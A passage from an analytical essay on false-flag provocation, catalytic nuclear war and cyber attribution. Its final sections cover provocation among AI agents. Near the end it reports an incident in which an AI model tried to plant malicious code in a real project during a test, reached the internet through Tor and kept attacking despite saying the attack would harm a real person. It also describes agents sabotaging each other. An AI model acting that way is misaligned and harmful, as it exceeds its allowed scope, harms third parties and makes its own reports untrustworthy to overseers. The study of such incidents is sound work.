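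Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, show why officials suspected Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Investigators also traced the intruders through Emirnet, a UAE internet provider that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The timing, targets and route fitted an Iraqi attempt to disrupt the deployment. Hamre briefed the president while the intrusion's origin was still unknown, according to CBS News' *A Hack In The Military's Armor*.

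After about a week, officials decided that they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers, but the foreign connection kept them from being sure, as Hamre recalled in Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*. *Nervous System*, a column from the consultancy BRG, describes a sceptic on the National Security Agency's red team, a group that attacks American networks to test them. He had planned a similar attack for an exercise, and he thought the real one looked meandering and almost pointless. His doubt was reasonable, though he was assuming that Iraq's hackers would be competent.

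The FBI followed the trail to the UAE "to no avail", OODA Loop reports. A court-ordered wiretap in the United States resolved the case. According to an FBI record held by the National Security Archive, agents searched the homes of two Californians on 25 February and interviewed them in front of their parents. Both were 16 and both confessed, one giving his motive as "power, dude". An older teenager in Israel had been guiding them.

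As far as anyone knows, the boys were not trying to frame Iraq, so the misidentification happened without a provocateur. Iraq was already the obvious suspect, and an unlucky choice of internet provider was enough to make it look responsible. The case shows that a provocateur might need little deception during a crisis.

Several things kept the mistake from doing harm. The Pentagon responded with round-the-clock shifts, a crisis team and a clean-up of its computers. None of this hurt Iraq, so there was nothing to undo when the suspicion proved wrong. The intruders had not caused enough damage to demand retaliation, and officials had about three weeks to investigate. These protections were weaker than they seem, however, because the United States was already preparing to strike Iraq for other reasons, and a false accusation would only have had to strengthen an existing case for war.

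### A nuclear warning in reply to a fake story

On 23 December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". He was answering a report on AWD News that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops into Syria. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, describes AWD News as a site known for fake news.

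Asif could have caught the fake easily. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the defence ministry that May, as IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* (2016) points out. Its first paragraph contradicted its headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016). The story fooled a minister in a nuclear-armed government despite this inconsistency, whereas Olympic Destroyer's forgers had to fool specialists.

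Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that the report was "entirely false", and Asif later deleted his post. He had only issued a warning, no crisis was under way between the two countries, and Israel was able to publicly deny making the threat. It isn't clear whether AWD News wanted to cause trouble or just attract readers.

Meyer, in *Fake News, Real Consequences*, warns that the same mistake during a nuclear standoff could have been disastrous. Meyer also notes that official secrecy often stops governments from confirming or denying stories about nuclear weapons, as happened in August 2016 with a false report that the United States had moved bombs from Turkey to Romania. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it could disown a quotation without discussing them. A false report about the location of a country's missiles would be much more awkward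 to refute.

### Catalytic war

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, begins an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with Asif's tweet and uses it to revive the Cold War idea of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

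No third party ever set off a war between nuclear powers, and many people considered it unlikely, partly because a terrorist group would have had great difficulty getting a nuclear weapon. Johnson argues that the third party may no longer need one, because it could manipulate the information that the nuclear powers rely on. He thinks AI and related technologies make this cheaper and more likely to succeed.

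He gives three reasons, which can reinforce each other. Modern warning systems collect more data than people can check, especially when its source is hard to verify. Nuclear command systems are becoming more automated, which exposes them to cyberattack and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. And AI makes convincing false images and recordings easier to produce. In a crisis, these problems would confront leaders who already expect the worst from their opponent and may have only minutes to respond.

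Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party attacks two nuclear-armed states and each blames the other. The warehouse example has the same structure. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, everybody knows who the provocateur is.

He illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, contains two more.

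| Scenario | What starts it | How it becomes a war | Is there an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber false flag | A non-state group deceives two nuclear powers, and each blames the other | One strikes first, and the other sees unprovoked aggression | Yes |
| False missile movements | An outsider spreads false data about one state's mobile launchers | The other state can't verify the data and strikes first | Yes |
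| Deepfake video | Hackers working for one state leak a fake video of another state's commanders planning an attack | The supposed target attacks, and the accused state escalates | Yes |
| "2030 Flash War" | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel | Each side's AI treats the other's precautions as threats, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours | No |
| "Operation Island Freedom" | China invades Taiwan | An American ship's AI mistakes reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several Chinese assets, and China answers with a limited nuclear demonstration | No |

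The Taiwan scenarios concern how fast a fight might grow once it has begun, when machines misread each other without outside interference. The scenarios with outsiders concern how false information starts the fight. In the cyber false flag, as in the warehouse, the deception only has to last until the first strike.

Johnson doesn't treat war as inevitable in the missile scenario. Automated tools might expose the false data, or the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomats. But a state preparing to attack would offer the same reassurance, so it would help much more if the rival could look at the launchers for itself.

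### Cyber agents in a spiral

All of Johnson's scenarios end in a major war. An essay by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a conflict that could begin well below that level. Two states use AI agents for offensive and defensive cyber operations. The offensive agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it into more of the target's network. The defensive agent learns that active defence, which can include striking back at an attacker, protects its network better than just blocking intrusions. Although each agent is doing what its owner asked, the result could be a spiral of cyberattacks with effects outside the network, unless people supervise the agents and have procedures for limiting escalation.

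Nobody lies to either agent in the cyber spiral scenario. The scenario matters to a provocateur because agents that had learned these habits would already be close to fighting. SIPRI separately considers it highly likely that states or other malicious actors will try to exploit interactions between agents, for purposes that include sabotage and spreading disinformation, but it doesn't describe an outsider starting the cyber spiral.

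The idea that agents might discover aggression for themselves looks less speculative than when SIPRI wrote about it. In Anthropic's experiment, agents given incompatible orders sabotaged each other without being told to. The newest model usually reached a truce, however, which SIPRI's scenario doesn't include. Agents that states had trained for cyber operations might be less free to agree to a truce.

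### The sceptics' case

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It objects to simulations such as Payne's, in which language models lead nuclear powers, because political leaders would never hand over that authority. Leaders tend to trust their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially reluctant to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

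There are also legal and practical reasons not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A US law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. Militaries want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly, but nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Opponents can also still manipulate AI systems through their input, which is a good reason to keep AI out of launch decisions.

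A human leader also has reason to distrust evidence that arrives at a suspiciously convenient moment, because the cost of being wrong is so high. Suppose a leader thinks that an enemy attack is coming with probability p. Let E be the harm done by striking when no attack was coming, and W the extra harm suffered by waiting when one really was. Striking first makes sense only if pW is larger than (1 − p)E, which means that p must be above

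E / (E + W).

If a mistaken nuclear strike would be 19 times as bad as waiting too long, a leader has to be more than 95% sure that an attack is real before launching. A country whose submarines could retaliate after a surprise attack loses relatively little by waiting, so its leader needs to be very sure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a forgery convincing enough to cause a diplomatic quarrel may be far from convincing enough to cause a nuclear war.

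The historical record also supports the sceptics. Johnson himself accepts that no catalytic nuclear war has occurred. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously but didn't launch. The false flags against North Korea, Iran and Poland in the previous decade led to no known retaliation, and Solar Sunrise and Asif's tweet ended harmlessly.

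This record is reassuring about attempts like those already made, but it can't rule out a substantial risk from a serious attempt. Ten failures in ten independent attempts to start a nuclear war would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been, and there may have been none, in which case the absence of a catalytic war is very little evidence about whether an attempt would succeed.

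### What people see before they decide

Johnson's main reply to the argument about human control is that control comes in degrees. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his book *AI and the Bomb*, quotes him as calling delegation to machines a "continuum" that includes informing decisions as well as making them. A president may keep sole authority to launch while software filters and summarises a million sensor readings. Leaders probably wouldn't blindly follow an AI's advice, as AI Frontiers says, but it is easier to reject a machine's recommendation than to notice that its account of the facts is wrong, particularly if nobody has time to consult another source.

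He is also less confident that leaders will be suspicious. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that leaders in a crisis will be inclined to assume the worst about the other side and less likely to insist on careful attribution. He also cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends more on what they already believe than on how gullible they are. A leader who already wants a confrontation may therefore accept convenient evidence that would make a more cautious leader suspicious. Qatar's neighbours fit this pattern if they were deceived at all. So do the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war, which AI Frontiers includes among its examples of states misjudging each other.

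Fear of striking by mistake also protects some countries better than others. Johnson worries most about states with weaker command systems or a stronger fear of destruction, and names North Korea, Pakistan and India. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack sees more harm in waiting too long, so its W is larger. If waiting too long seemed as bad as striking by mistake, the required confidence would fall from 95% to 50%.

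AI Frontiers accepts much of this. Its title is a warning that humans might start a nuclear war, and it argues that AI makes this more likely by intensifying arms races, deceiving leaders and shortening decision time. It says AI-generated material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce that to less than ten. The disagreement with Johnson is narrower than it first appears, because both expect people to give the order and think those people can be fooled. But AI Frontiers would rather restrict the weapons that shorten decision time than spend effort keeping AI out of launch systems.

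None of the three cases shows what happens when there is so little time. American officials needed about a week to start doubting Iraq's guilt in 1998 and about three weeks to find the culprits. Israel took a day to correct Asif, and Qatar's neighbours waited twelve days before imposing the blockade. The cases support the sceptics when a crisis is slow and somebody wants to check the facts.

The sceptics' argument is also much weaker below the nuclear level. States use AI at great speed in conventional war. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and AI helped sort through them. Under the formula, if a mistaken cyber response does only a third as much harm as failing to respond to a real attack, a defender needs just 25% confidence to act. A cyber agent that used this threshold would be easy to provoke,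 and people might not learn of its mistake until the other side had responded.

### Possible paths and unknown odds

In his 2025 note, Johnson defends fictional scenarios as a way to find paths to conflict that ordinary analysis may miss. They can do this because one coherent story is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. A story can also reveal a missing safeguard, such as a trusted way to ask a rival whether its launchers have really moved.

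A story can't show how likely the path is. Its writer chooses each event to lead to the next, and a false report that an officer checks and discards makes a poor scenario. Adding detail makes a story easier to imagine but less probable, because every detail has to come true. The missile scenario includes endings in which somebody discovers the deception, but Johnson has no data on how often those endings would occur.

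Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers for AI agents, though not for presidents. Developers would have to test their agents against those of other companies, and SIPRI points out that no framework yet requires or enables them to do so. Until developers run such tests, we shouldn't judge a scenario's credibility by whether its events happen on the date it gives. *AI and the Bomb* opens with a nuclear war between the United States and China in June 2025. The absence of a war that month doesn't count against Johnson, because he offered it as an illustration, not a forecast.

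## How investigators attribute cyberattacks

In 1998, American officials dropped their suspicion of Iraq because they kept investigating before they acted. Attribution has since become a profession, with specialised companies and government teams. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on interviews with analysts and published reports on real cases to describe how these investigators work.

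### From a trace to a name

An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an intrusion such as an internet address, a computed fingerprint that matches a known malicious file, or a pattern of behaviour. Sometimes an informant or an intercepted message reveals an attack before the victim notices it.

Analysts then look for other kinds of evidence. The examples below come from Rid and Buchanan and from *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of 19 notable attacks.

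| Evidence | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Stuxnet and a later program, Duqu, shared code that was not widely available | Groups also buy, share and copy code |
| Infrastructure | Attackers reuse servers to save money and effort | They also hijack other people's computers |
| Behaviour | The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" | Once somebody publishes a habit, others can copy it |
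| Victims | One spying program searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" | Several states may want the same files |
| Timing | Hackers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, at night and at weekends in Shanghai | Working hours are easy to fake |
| Intelligence sources | Intercepted calls, informants and satellite images | Few organisations have them, and those that do rarely show them |

Next, the analysts write down competing explanations. A small power cut, for instance, could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident caused by spies who were only exploring the network. A clue that fits all three doesn't help analysts choose, so they look for facts that contradict one. Kaspersky cleared North Korea of building Olympic Destroyer this way, by finding a build record that contradicted the rest of the file.

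People who didn't do the original work should then challenge the conclusion. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a separate team should repeat the whole investigation if the stakes are high enough. They worry about prejudice in particular. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators find that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company, and assume without proof that Iran ordered the attack.

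The analysts also state how confident they are. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a scale used by American intelligence agencies, reserves "high confidence" for judgments that rest on sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources, and few gaps or assumptions. The label describes the quality of the evidence without giving a probability, so a government that wanted to be 75% sure before retaliating, like the defender in one of the game theory examples, couldn't tell from the label whether it had reached that threshold. Labels from different investigators may not be comparable, since Davis and colleagues found no common confidence scale across the 19 attacks.

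Only then does somebody decide whether to accuse anyone in public, and that person is usually not one of the analysts.

### How, what, who and why

Rid and Buchanan divide the questions investigators try to answer into three levels. Tactical questions are about how the attack worked. Operational questions are about what kind of attack it was, including its overall design and the attacker's profile. Strategic questions are about who was responsible, why they did it, and what response would be appropriate. The answers usually become less certain with each level, because forensic evidence can show how an intruder got in but rarely shows a motive.

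An investigation published in June 2014 by the American security company CrowdStrike shows how analysts can get from code to an organisation. A researcher noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several coordinated intrusions, and registration records connected it to a real person. That person's online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats and of a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing because it combines several sources, but it doesn't show who ordered the intrusions.

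Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) separates attribution to a machine, to the person who used it, and to the party ultimately responsible. An investigator can identify the right machine but the wrong person or responsible party. Turla's victims, for example, could have traced an attack to an Iranian group's server and wrongly blamed Iran. Deciding who is ultimately responsible also involves law and politics. Davis and colleagues ask what to call a government that only hinted that it would welcome an attack, or that knew about one and ignored it.

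### Why some evidence deserves more weight

A clue is strong if it is much more likely to appear when the suspect is guilty than when the suspect is innocent. Clues that anyone can fake or share are weak. The Cipher Brief points out that typical signs of Russian hacking could come from many groups in Russia, with or without government support, or from foreigners posing as Russians. An attack's requirements are better evidence when they are expensive to meet. Whoever made Stuxnet needed to test it on the same type of centrifuge that Iran used, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

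More clues of the same kind may help little. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* warns that even several indicators of compromise may not be enough for attribution. An example calculation shows why.

Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, investigators think there is a 50% chance that suspect A carried out an attack. If A did it, every clue points to A. If someone else did it, there is a 20% chance that they forged the whole program to look like A's work, so that every clue in it points to A. Otherwise, each clue has a separate 10% chance of pointing to A by coincidence. The investigators also have an intercepted phone call that the attacker couldn't have forged. If A were innocent, there would be only a 10% chance of the call pointing to A.

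| Evidence pointing to A | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|
| One clue in the program | 78% |
| Two clues in the program | 83% |
| One hundred clues in the program | 83% |
| One clue in the program and the phone call | 97% |

Extra clues from the program make coincidence less likely, but a forger could have planted all of them. The phone call helps much more because somebody who controls the program doesn't control the call.

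American investigators used this advantage in Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. They combined forensic data with intercepted communications, informants and old overhead images, which they checked for new communications equipment on suspected buildings. A hacker who planted Russian words in a program to implicate Russia could not also have added equipment to those images. The investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call reasonable certainty.

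Sources that look independent may rely on the same earlier claim. According to Davis and colleagues, a group of companies connected the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to the Lazarus Group, less formal reports connected Lazarus to North Korea, and Symantec later connected the Bangladesh bank theft to Lazarus. Anyone who blames North Korea for the theft on this basis is relying on every link between the theft, Lazarus, and North Korea. If the link between Lazarus and North Korea were wrong, every accusation that depended on it would be wrong too, however many companies repeated it.

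### Impossible, solved or a matter of degree

When Rid and Buchanan wrote, many experts considered attribution one of the hardest problems in computer security and thought only a redesign of the internet could fully solve it. Attackers can route their traffic through innocent people's computers, change addresses and copy each other's methods, and nothing online is as hard to change as a fingerprint. Davis and colleagues report that Chinese officials have also suggested that attribution is nearly impossible.

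Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, took almost the opposite view in October 2012, saying that heavy spending on forensics was paying off and that the United States could locate attackers and hold them accountable. Egloff is more cautious in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, but also thinks that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity has been attributed, although the work remains tedious.

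Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a problem that is either solvable or unsolvable. Its quality depends on the investigators' skills, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. It also depends on the political stakes, since governments spend more on investigating more damaging attacks. In their phrase, attribution is "what states make of it". They accept that well-resourced states have a large advantage, but even the best team may do poorly if it has to investigate a skilled attacker in a hurry.

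This seems the best of the three positions. The pessimists have trouble explaining cases like the Shanghai photographs, and the optimists can't easily show that the attributions they count as successes are correct. A count of attributed attacks is a count of accusations, and few cases end with a confession or trial that could confirm the accusation. One exception was the 1986 intrusion at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which led to a trial in West Germany in 1990.

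But treating attribution as a matter of degree leaves open how much certainty is enough. Rid and Buchanan say that this is up to governments, and a government can decide too early. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for a 2015 attack on the power grid before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate. The security service may well have been right, but a country that accuses its usual enemy this quickly would be easy to provoke with a false flag attack.

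### How long it takes

The delay between an attack and an official accusation ranges from weeks to years.

| Attack | Official public accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | December 2014, by the US president | About a month |
| Servers running JetBrains software, from September 2023 | 13 December 2023, by American, British and Polish agencies | About three months |
| Democratic National Committee (DNC), 2016 | 7 October 2016, by the US government | At least four months |
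| American banks, 2012 | March 2016, in a US indictment | More than three years |
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | 29 April 2025, by France | Ten years |

In EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, a database of attributions since 2022, most attributions came within four months of the start of the attack, but some took 50 months or more. These figures understate how long governments take, because they include company reports, leaks and hackers who claimed credit for their own attacks. EuRepoC notes that official and legal attributions tend to take longer.

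The delay before a public accusation is also a poor measure of how long investigators needed to find the culprit. CrowdStrike blamed Russian state hackers for the DNC attack in June 2016, about four months before the US government did. American officials leaked their suspicion that Iran was behind the bank attacks long before the indictment. When Davis and colleagues wrote in 2017, the United States still hadn't officially accused China of stealing 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, although many people believed China was responsible.

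Governments have several reasons to keep quiet about who carried out a cyberattack. Publishing evidence can expose an informant or a tapped network, and naming a culprit creates pressure to respond and alerts the attackers. In 2014, the operators of a spying campaign called Careto shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. If other networks are still at risk, though, a government has a good reason to speak sooner. The JetBrains advisory in *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*, a list of warnings from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, named Russia's foreign intelligence service while the attacks were still going on and described its methods so that others could defend themselves.

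Rid and Buchanan think governments are too secretive. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible and helps other potential victims protect themselves. It also lets outside experts find mistakes, which matters most if somebody has planted the evidence.

### Who makes the accusation

Cybersecurity companies publish most of the detailed evidence. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) reports that they sell some of their reports through six-figure subscriptions, and it describes the industry as having a "counterproductive obsession with attribution". Davis and colleagues add that companies want to publish quickly to attract clients, while their competitors have a motive to disagree. Some companies also have ties to governments. The CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye, and critics have accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. The names companies give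 to attackers also cause confusion, since Kaspersky's Sofacy, FireEye's APT28 and CrowdStrike's Fancy Bear are largely the same group.

Governments have better sources but show less of their evidence. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the official American statement on the DNC hack gave no evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence and few give a level of confidence.

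The same study found that states increasingly coordinate their accusations, while EuRepoC finds that joint statements remain exceptionally rare. Both can be true, because governments can coordinate separate statements. A joint statement shows that governments are willing to share the political risk, but if they all rely on one country's intercepts, it is still only one piece of evidence.

The United Nations has agreed on principles for attributing cyberattacks but not on a procedure. In 2015, a UN group of government experts, including some from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should substantiate accusations against each other, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. These principles aren't binding, and they don't set a standard of proof or specify who should judge the evidence. Still, France and Czechia have both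 cited violations of the wider set of UN norms when accusing other states, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*.

A later round of UN talks ended in July 2025. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) reports that the talks produced a worldwide directory of government contacts and a plan for a permanent forum. The directory could help an accused government deliver a denial quickly, but it can't help the other side decide whether to believe the denial. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, states disagreed about whether to write new norms or carry out the existing ones, and left the question to the new forum.

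Davis and colleagues propose an independent body to investigate major attacks at the victim's request and publish the evidence. It would have 20 to 40 members from companies, universities and research organisations. Small teams would investigate, and the other members would try to find flaws in their conclusions. Governments could volunteer information but couldn't join, because they hide their evidence, accuse each other for political reasons, and would steer the body away from their own operations. Microsoft, which paid for the study, had made its own proposal for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

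One argument for such a body comes from Mueller, who doubts that a worldwide coalition would ever impose sanctions without a recognised standard and process for attribution. Davis and colleagues also point to the international investigation into the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected its findings, but the published technical evidence persuaded most others.

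The proposed attribution body faces serious objections. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have the sources to attribute the most sophisticated attacks with great certainty. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases need government intelligence, and say that the body should admit when it can't reach a conclusion for that reason. Without a treaty behind it, the body would have no power to demand evidence. Some of its members would come from companies with government ties, though a varied membership might limit their influence. Future forgers can also learn from published evidence which clues to plant.

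The first of these objections is weaker for false flags, because a body that can't identify the attacker may still be able to clear the party the attacker framed. Kaspersky showed without secret intelligence that somebody had forged the best evidence against North Korea. A finding like that might be enough to stop two states that are close to retaliating against each other.

### What AI changes

AI makes it harder to infer an attacker's resources from the quality of its software. Check Point Research investigated VoidLink, a professional-looking malware framework whose planning documents suggested a large, well-funded organisation. A single person had probably built a working version in less than a week with an AI model, which had also written the plan. Analysts discovered this through the developer's security mistake, not from the malware itself, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat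 Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). The argument that only a state could have written a program is now much weaker. The argument that Stuxnet's developers needed centrifuges to test it still holds, because AI can't supply the hardware.

Programs written with the same model also tend to look alike. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 malicious files with signs of AI use between February 2025 and February 2026, and could link only about 1.4% to groups it already knew. It found that a model leaves the same stylistic traces whether its user is a spy or an ordinary criminal. But users leave traces too, such as instructions in Russian or citation markers from a chatbot's web search that they forgot to delete. The collected files probably come from the more careless users, because Arctic Wolf searched for such traces.

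An AI system can also imitate a particular group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pose as five known hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea in attacks on test networks. In the ten attacks that succeeded, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The worry is reasonable, but matching a profile is easier than fooling an investigator, because many groups share techniques and profiles leave out the servers, payments and people behind an attack. In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also took over the same piece of the defenders' own software, although no profile specified this. An investigator who saw this in attacks by supposedly unrelated groups might suspect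 that one AI model was behind them all.

Researchers can already identify which model wrote a piece of ordinary code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports picking the right model out of 20 nearly 90% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) studies the same problem for programs written in C. However, a popular model has millions of users, so identifying the model barely narrows down who carried out an attack. It could still lead investigators to a company with records of who used the model.

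Some analysts think the effect on attribution will be modest. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues find that AI makes it easier to copy another group's campaign from a published report. They also find that an expert still has to finish the code and that more sophisticated analysis can expose the copy. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that Russian and Chinese state hackers have mainly used AI to refine abilities they already had. This finding is less reassuring about provocateurs, who may be newcomers without such abilities.

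AI may also help investigators. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that looks up threat intelligence and reasons about who was responsible. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tests language models on many analyst tasks, including matching an attack to a group, recognising reused servers and spotting planted clues. AI could make attribution faster, which matters because time is one of the main limits on doing it well. But Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, especially when they had few labelled examples. More examples may not solve this, because most past cases have no confirmed culprit, and a model trained on published accusations will also learn their mistakes.

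## Detecting and responding to provocation among AI agents

Most of what cyber investigators know about weighing evidence applies to AI agents with little change. For example, ten log entries that one outsider could have written are barely stronger evidence than one. Investigators should still write down competing explanations. There are many for conflicts between agents, including that an outsider deceived one agent, that the owners gave their agents incompatible orders, or that one agent misbehaved on its own.

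It also makes sense to separate identifying a suspect from deciding how to respond. In cyber attribution, different people usually do these two jobs. If a single agent reads a log, picks a culprit and takes the culprit's loading slots, no one has a chance to object before it acts.

Finding out who is behind a cyberattack often takes months, while two booking agents could retaliate against each other dozens of times in a few minutes. Agents therefore need rules for what to do while nobody knows who is responsible for a provocation.

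An owner can easily ask another agent to check the evidence, but the second opinion may add little if both agents run on the same model. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of forgery 10% of the time. All three miss it in 0.1% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are copies that fail on the same forgeries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a related warning about AI judges whose errors match those of the agents they evaluate.

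One large advantage of investigating an agent rather than a human suspect is that its owner can record everything it reads, writes and does, then put the same model back in the same position and see how it acts.

### Replaying an incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this with its own July 2026 incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test. No outsider provoked the model, but the investigators wanted to know whether a false belief about the target explained the attack. A's owner would have the same question about the warehouse.

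According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. The activity began on 25 July, but staff didn't notice it until 28 July. General security monitoring had picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The agents' transcripts contained much better evidence than the traffic did, but the institute had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.

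Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether that explained its actions. Long-running agents periodically condense their history into a summary, so the researchers produced a summary of the model's history up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", added up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

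With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued to attack or prepare to attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the model's mistaken belief changed its answers but not its actions, so the belief can't fully explain the attack. Someone who read only the original transcript might have attributed the attack to an honest mistake about who was real.

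A's owner could use the same method by replaying the night in the warehouse without the forged cancellations. If A's agent then left B's slots alone, the forgery probably caused the attack. If it took them anyway, the forgery would be a weaker explanation. Either way, the replay would not identify the outsider or show that the cancellations were false.

A replay could also wrongly clear an agent, because suspecting a test generally led models not to attack. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in these replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test. GPT-6 Astra concluded so often that its surroundings were simulated that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results. Chance also affects the results, since three attacks in 25 runs are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

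The replays provide less evidence about motive. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, neither of which they could verify. Some results depended on which question the models were asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in three of the seven.

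An owner can't keep an agent from being provoked just by having it ask itself whether retaliation would be justified, because the agent may give the right answer and retaliate anyway.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 gave fewer invalid reasons, but often in a similar mix, which is some evidence that related models make the same mistakes. An agent told to win loading slots might be similarly quick to accept evidence that a rival had attacked it.

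The replay study appeared on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day, and the institute was also sharing transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Few disputes between companies would get that much attention. Each company might also hold only its own agent's records, so A's owner might have to replay its agent against an imitation of B's.

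Complete records also don't guarantee that anyone will look in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests. The search missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first pass to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. Human readers couldn't do a search on that scale, but an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

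### Knowing who sent a message

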